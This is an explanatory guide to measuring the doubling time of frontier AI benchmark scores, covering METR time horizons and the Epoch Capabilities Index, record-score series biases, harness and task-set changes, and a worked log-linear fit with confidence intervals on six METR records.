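# How to Measure the Doubling Time of Frontier AI Benchmark Scores

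## What a doubling time says about AI progress

The doubling time of AI progress is how long the best score on a measure of AI ability takes to double. Researchers estimate it to compare the pace of progress in different periods and to project where scores may be in a year or two. Most of these measures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score is the mark a model earns under that rule, and a leaderboard ranks models by score.

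The latest record alone is a poor guide to whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. In its data of 1 September 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro beat the previous record by 3.2 points, 49 days after the model that had set it. Claude Fable 5 then beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, 47 days later. These gains are equivalent to about 24 and 6 points a year. Someone looking only at the latest record could have concluded that progress was speeding up in April and slowing down in June, but the line that Epoch AI fitted through all thirteen records since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year.

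The longer record to study is therefore the frontier series, which consists of every score that was the highest yet when its model came out, with its date. Claude Fable 5 is in the series with 162.5 points in June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol came out a month later and outscored all but two of the models before it, but it is not in the series because its 161.1 points did not beat Claude Fable 5's score.

### Growth rate and doubling time

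A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Suppose the best score is y₁ at date t₁ and y₂ at a later date t₂. The doubling time T is then

T = (t₂ − t₁) / log₂(y₂ / y₁)

The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so log₂ of 2 is 1 and log₂ of 8 is 3. The formula therefore divides the elapsed time by the number of doublings. If the best score rises from 10 to 40 in twelve months, the ratio is 4, which is two doublings, so the doubling time is six months. The ratio doesn't have to be a power of two. A rise from 10 to 25 over the same period is 1.32 doublings, so the doubling time is 9.1 months.

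For a doubling time of T months, the growth rate is 1/T doublings per month, and the score grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year.

| Doubling time | Growth rate (doublings per year) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 2 |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 |

People report the same change as a doubling time, a growth rate or a yearly growth factor, and the choice affects how dramatic it sounds. When a doubling time shortens from 7 months to 4, it falls by 43%, the growth rate rises by 75%, and the yearly factor becomes 2.4 times as large. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives yearly factors of about 3 before 2024 and about 10 at the start of 2026. These correspond to doubling times of roughly 7.6 and 3.6 months.

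The growth rate is the safest of the three for comparisons because doublings add up over time, unlike doubling times. If the doubling time is 12 months in one year and 4 months in the next, the two years contain 1 + 3 = 4 doublings. The doubling time over the whole 24 months is therefore 6 months, not the 8 months you would get by averaging 12 and 4. The growth rate is also easier to use when growth stops, because it is zero while the doubling time is infinite.

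Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16. A steady exponential is a straight line on such an axis. To see why, write the score as y = y₀ · 2^(t/T), where y₀ is the score at the start, and take the logarithm of both sides:

log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T

That is the equation of a straight line in t, and its slope is 1/T, the growth rate. Progress accelerates in this sense when the line bends upward, which means the doubling time gets shorter. Gains can increase without any acceleration. A score that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 at six-month intervals gains 1, then 2, then 4, but its growth rate stays the same. If the next value is 14, the gain of 6 is the largest so far, but progress by this measure has slowed because the doubling time has lengthened from 6 months to 7.4.

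Under a steady exponential trend, the score doubles at regular intervals while its growth rate stays constant. Everyday language blurs this distinction, as when Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes an exponential trend as "a doubling in growth".

### Three kinds of measure

The formula presupposes a quantity for which doubling means something. Published measures of AI ability differ a good deal on this point.

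**Percentage scores.** Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that a model solves. Such a score has a ceiling of 100%, or somewhat less if some of the items are faulty. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in March 2023, so no later model can double its score. GPT-4 solved only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of much harder competition problems, which left room for several doublings. GPT-5 reached 91% on that set in August 2025, so that score can't double again either.

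According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate like this within one to three years. Someone then builds a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that its scores are not comparable with the old ones, so the trend line ends.

**The time horizon.** METR's answer was to measure models in units of human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure and obtained it in three steps:

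1. They had skilled people do the tasks and timed them. The 170 tasks ranged from about 1 second to around 30 hours of human time. Picking out a shell script in a list of four files takes 3 seconds, for example, and speeding up a trading simulation with specialised graphics-processor code takes 8 hours.
2. They had each AI model attempt each task about eight times and recorded how often it succeeded. Success falls as tasks get longer. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* gives the range for the models of early 2025: nearly 100% on tasks that take people under four minutes, and about 10% on tasks of more than four hours.
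3. For each model they fitted a falling S-shaped curve (a logistic curve) to success against task length, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that study, had a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%, so a time horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

The models METR tests usually finish a task several times faster than a person does, so a model's time horizon isn't the length of time it can work by itself. The horizon also isn't a strict cutoff between the tasks a model solves and the tasks it fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the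 rest.

The time horizon has no ceiling by definition, since a task can always be longer, but the available tasks limit what can be measured. METR marks values above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it used for most of 2026, and Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

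A doubled horizon means that models can complete tasks twice as long on METR's task set, which is mostly software work that a program can mark. Coast FM described this as AI getting "twice as good" about every seven months, which the measurement doesn't support. In the post accompanying the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR wrote that the models of the day could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on real research work are both shorter and slower to grow.

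**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).** The ECI avoids the ceiling differently, by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all the results, which estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each AI model. That ability is the AI model's ECI score. A good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than a good result on an easy one. Epoch AI explains that the scale is arbitrary and has no highest possible score. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to get convenient numbers.

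A doubling time is meaningless for a score with an arbitrary zero, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A rise from 130 to 150 is an increase of 15%, but if Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the same rise would be from 30 to 50, an increase of 67%. The difference is 20 points in both cases, so people measure progress on the ECI in points per year and identify acceleration by a steeper line rather than a shorter doubling time.

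In this respect the ECI behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. By that conversion, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings a year, or a doubling time of a little over four months. The conversion is rough, and the relationship between the two measures may have changed since the launch.

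### Who relies on these trends

Forecasters use doubling times most directly. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin disagrees. An error in the growth rate compounds over such an extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues counted a working month as 167 hours, which is about 7.4 doublings from the one-hour horizon of early 2025. Those doublings take 52 months if the doubling time is seven months and 30 months if it is four, so a forecaster who picks the wrong one of these rates is off by nearly two years.

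The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street searching the same chart for signs that the boom is slowing or accelerating, with hundreds of billions of dollars already spent on data centres and chips in the hope that the line keeps rising. If scores level off because a benchmark is near its ceiling, investors could mistake this for a slowdown in AI progress and move a lot of money for no reason.

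Doubling times matter to governments too. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks grow, and that outsiders find that pace hard to see. A government that misses an acceleration has less time than it thinks to write rules and build up its own testing. If it reacts to a false alarm, meaning a reported change when the underlying growth rate has stayed the same, it uses up effort and credibility that it may need later.

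Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI) that by the time it reaches that threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. It then let METR examine the claim from inside the company for eleven weeks.

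METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests partly on a comparison of growth rates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is consistent with a doubled pace, but also with one clearly short of double. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

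If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, Anthropic would be taking burdensome precautions early. If it is near the top and Anthropic waits for firmer proof, the company will be training stronger models before the protections are in place, which looks like the worse mistake. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed its threshold. The blogger Zvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The case against that reading came from adding Anthropic's unreleased models to the series.

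## Choosing the scale and building the series of record scores

Before fitting a curve, anyone estimating a doubling time has to choose which quantity to measure, decide which models' scores go into the series, and check that those scores are comparable. These steps can change the estimate as much as the fitting does.

### Can the quantity double?

"Twice as much" only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. Percentage scores often lack one because a model can score above 0% by guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so a model that improves from 30% to 35% has doubled its lead over guessing, but its score has risen by only a sixth. The measured improvement also depends on whether you count successes or failures. A model that improves from 90% to 95% gets about 6% more tasks right and half as many wrong. A doubling time for a percentage score is therefore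 only safe when guessing earns nothing and every score in the series is still low.

The ECI's zero is arbitrary because of the formula behind it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of AI model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the AI model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is a logistic curve, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so the researchers could set zero anywhere. They set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a fairly easy benchmark. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

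Ho and colleagues converted these scores into time horizons by fitting a straight line from capability to the logarithm of METR's horizon. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. Their frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, which corresponds on that line to a horizon doubling time of about four months.

The time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit. METR (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, describes it as an amount of serial human labour, or work that has to be done in sequence. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour. Completing twice as many separate tasks therefore doesn't double a model's horizon.

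### The objection that capability has no natural scale

A model with a time horizon of 60 minutes isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a horizon of 30 minutes. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI supports claims about how many times more capable one model is than another. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude that she is 50% better, because the test ranks the pupils without measuring the size of the gap in their ability.

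Lewis applies this to METR's horizon estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that capability may be closer to the logarithm of the horizon. AI would then be improving in roughly equal steps, and the horizon would grow exponentially because people need exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them. But he considers the choice between the two interpretations largely a matter of taste.

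Lewis is right that the data can't settle this, because an exponential in minutes is a straight line in log-minutes, and both descriptions fit equally well. But a doubling time doesn't need a scale of capability. "The longest task that the best model completes half the time doubles every four months" is a claim about tasks and hours, and anyone can check it by giving next year's models longer tasks. We can also ask whether that length grew faster in one year than in another. But if the growth rate of the horizon is 1.5 times as high, it doesn't follow that AI itself is improving 1.5 times as fast.

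Lewis also raises a more serious problem for comparisons between periods. METR's task set combines a collection of very short tasks with a collection of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress will produce a steeper line once models reach them. METR's trend bends upward around 2024, near the point where the two collections meet. Many new reasoning benchmarks also entered the ECI around then, which could have bent its trend in the same way. Lewis says the evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive. But if he is right, the two measures don't independently confirm an acceleration that appears in both.

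### Does every doubling mean the same?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to see whether equal ratios of human time correspond to equal steps in difficulty. METR's standard method assumes that they do. It models the chance p that an AI solves a task of t minutes as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

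where α depends on how able the AI is and β on how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t therefore lowers the left-hand side by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), which can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others. They gave every AI the same curve, so f describes how human time converts into difficulty for AI in general.

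The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For an AI, a task that takes a person half an hour is on average barely harder than one that takes two minutes, so moving a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains. The new curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all twelve accuracy measures the researchers tried. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era.

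The frontier crossed the flat stretch during 2024, but the fast growth in METR's trend that year is not just an artefact of it. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their ability estimates directly, without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). Their explanation is that METR's estimate for each model draws on all the tasks, so a local flat stretch barely affects it. For models in that stretch, METR's figure may be wrong as a number of minutes but still be a good measure of the model's ability on this task set. The match could break down for longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the 30 hours that METR's tasks cover.

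### Which models go into the series

The frontier series includes only models that beat every earlier score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares this approach with three other ways of preparing the same data, and each has its own bias.

| Series | What goes in | Bias it avoids | Bias it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record on release | Each model that beat all earlier ones, once, at its release date | Models far behind the frontier don't pull the line down | Favours lucky scores, and periods with many records get more weight |
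| Named releases | The main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Doesn't select models by their scores | Includes models below the record and misses records by other companies |
| Daily maximum | The current record on every day | Busy periods don't get extra weight | Depends on when companies choose to release |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line from each record to the next, read off every day | Depends much less on release frequency | Credits the public frontier with progress before anyone had released it |

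The daily maximum and the interpolated series can differ a lot between releases. In METR's January 2026 estimates, GPT-5 held the record on 1 October 2025 with a horizon of 214 minutes, so the daily maximum for that date is 214. The next record was Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on 24 November. The interpolated value for 1 October is about 262 minutes, because the date is halfway between the two releases and the line is straight on a logarithmic scale.

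Epoch AI interpolates because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose the best model inside the AI companies improves steadily and its horizon doubles every six months. If the companies release a model once a year, the newest public model is on average six months old. If they switch to monthly releases, it is on average two weeks old. The switch raises the daily maximum by almost one extra doubling, although the companies are improving their models no faster. Interpolation avoids this because every release lies on the same trend line, so the points between releases do too.

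Both daily series turn six records between March 2023 and November 2025 into 987 daily values, but those values contain only six measurements' worth of evidence. A standard formula that treats them as independent will give a confidence interval that is far too narrow. In Epoch AI's study, the broad conclusions were the same for all four series, which suggests they didn't depend on the choice of series.

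### Why record scores are too high

Every measured score includes some random error, and the highest of several scores is probably an overestimate. Suppose that five models all have a true horizon of 100 minutes, and that the measurement error has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest of the five measured horizons will average about 150 minutes. With two models the average would be about 120 minutes, and with ten it would be about 170.

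If this bias stays the same over time, it raises the whole line without changing the growth rate. It becomes a problem when testers start measuring more models, because going from two comparable models to ten adds about half a doubling to the record without any real progress. A lucky record also keeps later models out of the series until one beats the inflated score.

METR's confidence intervals imply an error of roughly half a doubling, but the real bias is probably smaller than in this example. Much of METR's uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the set. A set that is too easy raises all the models' scores, but only errors that differ between models affect which one scores highest.

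Such errors can still be large. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) recalculated METR's estimates without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done exceptionally well on a few of the public machine-learning tasks. METR found no sign of cheating, so the high score appears to be real, but a slightly different task set could have produced a much smaller record.

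Testing the record-holder on new tasks is a better check than rerunning the same tasks, which removes only the luck that varies from run to run. Analysts can also repeat their calculation with the named releases, since nobody chose those models for their high scores.

### Measuring every model in the same way

Each score should be plotted at the model's release date, as METR does, not at the test date. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and sometimes publishes much later. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, but METR didn't add it to its chart until 3 February 2026. Its horizon of 237 minutes beat GPT-5's 214, so by release date it held the record for six days, until Claude Opus 4.5 came out. An analyst who built the series in January would have missed that record, and sorting by publication date would have excluded it.

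Evaluators do not measure every model. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A long gap between records may therefore occur because a model that would have set a record was not tested.

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools and manages its work on a task. In its announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, METR reported results for five models in both its old harness system, Vivaria, and its new one, Inspect. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer in Inspect, rising from 122 minutes to 164.

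These differences matter most when a series mixes the two systems. OpenAI released GPT-4o 338 days before o3. The doubling time between them is 101 days if both scores come from Vivaria and 91 days if both come from Inspect. If GPT-4o's score comes from Vivaria and o3's from Inspect, it is 110 days, and the reverse gives 85 days. On the new task set, the two systems gave very similar results for the three models that METR tried in both, so the size of this problem also depends on the tasks.

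A model can fail in an unsuitable harness for reasons that have little to do with its ability, so using one harness for every model isn't necessarily fairer. METR chooses a harness for each model after trying it on a small separate set of tasks. Either policy can give a consistent series as long as the testers don't switch policies halfway through.

**Spending.** METR limits the time and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) that each attempt can use, then checks whether the limit was high enough. If later models get a larger budget, their scores reflect the extra spending as well as any improvement in the models. The best score at any price and the best score for ten dollars a task are both reasonable to track, but they may have different doubling times.

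For Time Horizon 1.1, METR updated 53 existing tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% on the new task set, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lower scores at the start and higher ones at the end make the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, which could explain part of the change. But the doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone also fell, from 188 days on the old tasks to 148 on the new ones.

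METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend. The revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, and the blog post *METR Time Horizons* reported that estimates of AI progress had become a lot faster. The drop to 89 days came from the change in measurement and isn't evidence that AI sped up. Most of the difference between the recent and long-run pace was already visible on the old tasks, where the doubling time was 109 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019.

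The safest way to handle a revised task set is to test the old models again, but this isn't always possible. METR kept its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new series. The combined series again gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the early scores might also have fallen on the new tasks, as GPT-4's did.

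### A worked example: six records from METR

A table in METR's January 2026 announcement gives new estimates for seven models. Six of them form a frontier series that is small enough to analyse by hand:

| Model | Release date | Days since GPT-4 | Time horizon at 50% (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 6 November 2023 | 237 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
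| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 170–729 |

The seventh model is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. Its horizon was 101 minutes, with an interval from 58 to 170. It drops out of the series because o3 had reached 121 minutes five weeks earlier. The two models' intervals overlap so much that Claude Opus 4 could be the better one on this kind of work, but the rule for records uses only the central estimates.

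The November 2023 version of GPT-4 enters the series of record scores by a similarly small margin. It beat the original GPT-4 by 0.1 minutes, so either model could be ahead. On METR's old task set, it scored 8.5 minutes and the original scored 5.4, which looked like a clear improvement.

The example has a gap of more than fifteen months between November 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Several models set records during that time, including GPT-4o and o1, but METR's table omits them. The six points can therefore show how much the horizon grew during the gap, but not when it grew.

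The values in the table aren't fully comparable either. METR ran the original GPT-4 on the new tasks in the old harness because OpenAI was retiring the model. In March 2026, METR also lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% after fixing a mistake in its calculations. The January values are still useful for a worked example because they all come from the same task set and the same calculation. Replacing only some of them with later figures would create a mixed series and make the doubling time unreliable.

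## Fitting the exponential and stating its uncertainty

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the record scores gives a doubling time based on all the records. The scatter of the records around the line gives a first estimate of the uncertainty. A spreadsheet is enough for the calculation, but the standard confidence interval leaves out some of the errors that matter most for AI benchmarks.

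### The calculation

Suppose the series has n records, each with a release date tᵢ in days and a score yᵢ.

1. Take the base-2 logarithm of every score: zᵢ = log₂ yᵢ.
2. Fit the line z = a + bt by least squares, which means choosing a and b to make the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible.
3. Divide 1 by the slope. The slope b is the growth rate in doublings per day, so 1/b is the doubling time in days.

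Writing t̄ and z̄ for the averages, the slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(zᵢ − z̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The vertical distance from the line to a record is that record's residual, rᵢ. The typical size of the residuals is

s = √( Σrᵢ² / (n − 2) )

and the standard error of the slope is

SE(b) = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The standard error is roughly how far the fitted slope typically falls from the true one because of random scatter. It shrinks when the records lie closer to the line, when there are more of them, and when their dates are further apart. The 95% interval is b ± t* × SE(b), where t* comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. t* is close to 2 for a long series and 2.78 for six records.

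### The six METR records

The average date of the six records is day 596.2, and the average logarithm is 5.424. The numerator of the slope formula is 5,528 and the denominator is 757,071, so b is 0.0073 doublings a day. The doubling time is 137 days, or about four and a half months.

| Model | Day | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon | Fitted line (minutes) | Residual (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
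| GPT-4 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 | 2.1 | +0.74 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 237 | 3.6 | 1.85 | 7.0 | −0.95 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 60 | 5.91 | 78 | −0.37 |
| o3 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 | 100 | +0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 | 178 | +0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 | 309 | +0.05 |

The squared residuals sum to 1.735, so s is 0.66 doublings. The standard error of the slope is then 0.66 / 870 = 0.00076 doublings a day.

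### Why the interval is lopsided

The multiplier for four degrees of freedom is 2.776, so the growth rate is 0.0073 ± 0.0021, or between 0.0052 and 0.0094 doublings a day. Inverting these limits gives a doubling time between 106 and 192 days. The range extends 31 days below the estimate of 137 and 55 days above it, because a given change in the growth rate alters the doubling time more when growth is slow.

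The interval should be calculated for the growth rate, b, and then converted to doubling time, 1/b. The estimate of b is a weighted sum of the logarithms, so if the errors in the logarithms are symmetric, the error in b is too, but the error in 1/b isn't. One shortcut divides SE(b) by b² and treats the result, here 14 days, as the standard error of the doubling time. This gives a symmetric interval of 98 to 176 days, which starts 8 days too low and ends 16 days too low.

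Calculating the interval for the growth rate is also more informative when the data are weak. If the standard error were four times as large, the interval for the growth rate would run from −0.0011 to 0.0157 doublings a day. Those data would be consistent with any doubling time above 64 days, with no growth, and with a slow decline. A symmetric interval for the doubling time would not show these possibilities.

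### Fitting logarithms or minutes

You can also fit the curve y = A · 2^(t/T) directly to the horizons in minutes, choosing A and T to minimise the squared errors. For the six records this gives 143 days, close to the 137 days from the logarithms. But the two methods depend on different records, as small changes to the data show:

| Change to the data | Fit to logarithms | Fit to minutes |
|---|---|---|
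| None | 137 days | 143 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 lowered by 20%, to 256 minutes | 140 days | 175 days |
| GPT-4 doubled, to 7 minutes | 153 days | 143 days |

If the exponential is fitted to horizons in minutes, the latest and largest scores dominate the fit. GPT-5's horizon is 36 minutes, or 20%, above the log-linear fit. The November 2023 GPT-4's horizon is barely half its fitted value, but that is a gap of only about 3 minutes. When the errors are squared in minutes, GPT-5's counts over 100 times as much as GPT-4's. When they are squared in logarithms, GPT-4's counts about 13 times as much as GPT-5's.

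The better scale for the fit is the one on which the scores have errors of similar size. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 100 times as wide in minutes as its interval for GPT-4, but both span 2.1 doublings. Time horizons therefore suit a fit to their logarithms, whereas a fit to minutes would give the most weight to the scores with the largest errors.

Logarithms cause problems with very small scores. A score of zero has no logarithm, and going from half a second to three seconds counts as 2.6 doublings, as many as going from one hour to six. One of the main researchers on METR's original study thinks it doesn't matter which of those two values is right for GPT-2, because the slope of the long trend is much the same either way. But *Think Fast* (2026), which measures the horizons of models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, leaves GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of its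 main trend. Its researchers had to set a minimum value for such weak models, and the doubling time depended on the minimum they chose. Refitting a long trend without the earliest models is a useful check before relying on it.

### What a high R² shows

R² is the share of the variation in the logarithms that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σrᵢ² / Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²

R² for the six records is 1 − 1.735/42.1 = 0.96. This high value is not strong support for an exponential, because R² only compares the fitted line with a flat line at the average. Almost any sloping line fits far better than a flat one when scores have risen a hundredfold.

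A log-linear fit can have a high R² even when growth is not exponential. If a benchmark's best scores in successive years are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, the doubling time lengthens from 6 months at the start to 23 months at the end, but the fit still has an R² of 0.94.

A high R² doesn't guarantee a precise doubling time. The main trend in *Think Fast* has an R² of 0.84 and a doubling time of 373 days, but the 95% interval runs from 167 to 691 days.

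Comparing the exponential with other curves is more informative. In METR's original time-horizon paper, later retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported an R² of at least 0.96 for an exponential. They also tried a straight line through the horizons in minutes and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date, but both fitted poorly. METR's method doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so it doesn't build the exponential pattern into the scores.

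Other curves are harder to rule out. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential, so METR warns that small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. A double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well. Kwa and colleagues had only eleven frontier models and thought that extra parameters would mostly fit noise. That is a good reason to describe past growth with the simple curve, but it isn't evidence that growth will stay exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same point. It estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months if growth is exponential, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, which its author considers too narrow.

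The residuals are also worth checking, even when R² is high. The line through the six records has an R² of 0.96, but it implies 1.7 doublings between the two versions of GPT-4, whose scores are almost the same.

### Where the error comes from

Part of each residual is measurement noise, since a model that solves a task on one attempt may fail on the next. More attempts reduce this noise less than they would if the attempts were independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that independent attempts would give the same result every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. An eighth attempt at a task therefore adds less information than a first attempt at a new one.

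The rest of the scatter would remain even with perfect measurements, because model releases don't follow a smooth curve. Some models are unusually good for their release date at the kind of task METR uses, and others come out late. The typical residual in the worked example, 0.66 doublings (a factor of about 1.6), combines this scatter with measurement noise, and the regression can't separate the two.

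With so few records, a single model can change the result a lot. Removing the original GPT-4 lowers the doubling time to 112 days, while removing the November 2023 version, which barely qualified as a record, raises it to 151 days. Removing any one of the other four gives between 136 and 140 days.

The choice of tasks affects all the models together. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every horizon might be 50% too long, but the growth rate would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon.

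But the slope does change if the error grows with task length. Suppose mistakes in the task times made every logarithm 10% too large. The growth rate would also be 10% too high, but R² and the standard error as a percentage of the slope would stay the same, so the regression would not reveal the error.

Kwa and colleagues met a similar problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to open-source software. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rose from 6.4 to 39 minutes on METR's tasks, or 2.6 doublings. On SWE-bench Verified it rose from 0.83 to 51 minutes, or 5.9 doublings. The researchers attributed the difference to the benchmark's time estimates, which came from annotators rather than timed work. They had counted each task in the "under 15 minutes" group as 3.9 minutes, but people took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to do four of them. Underestimating the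 time easy tasks take made the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

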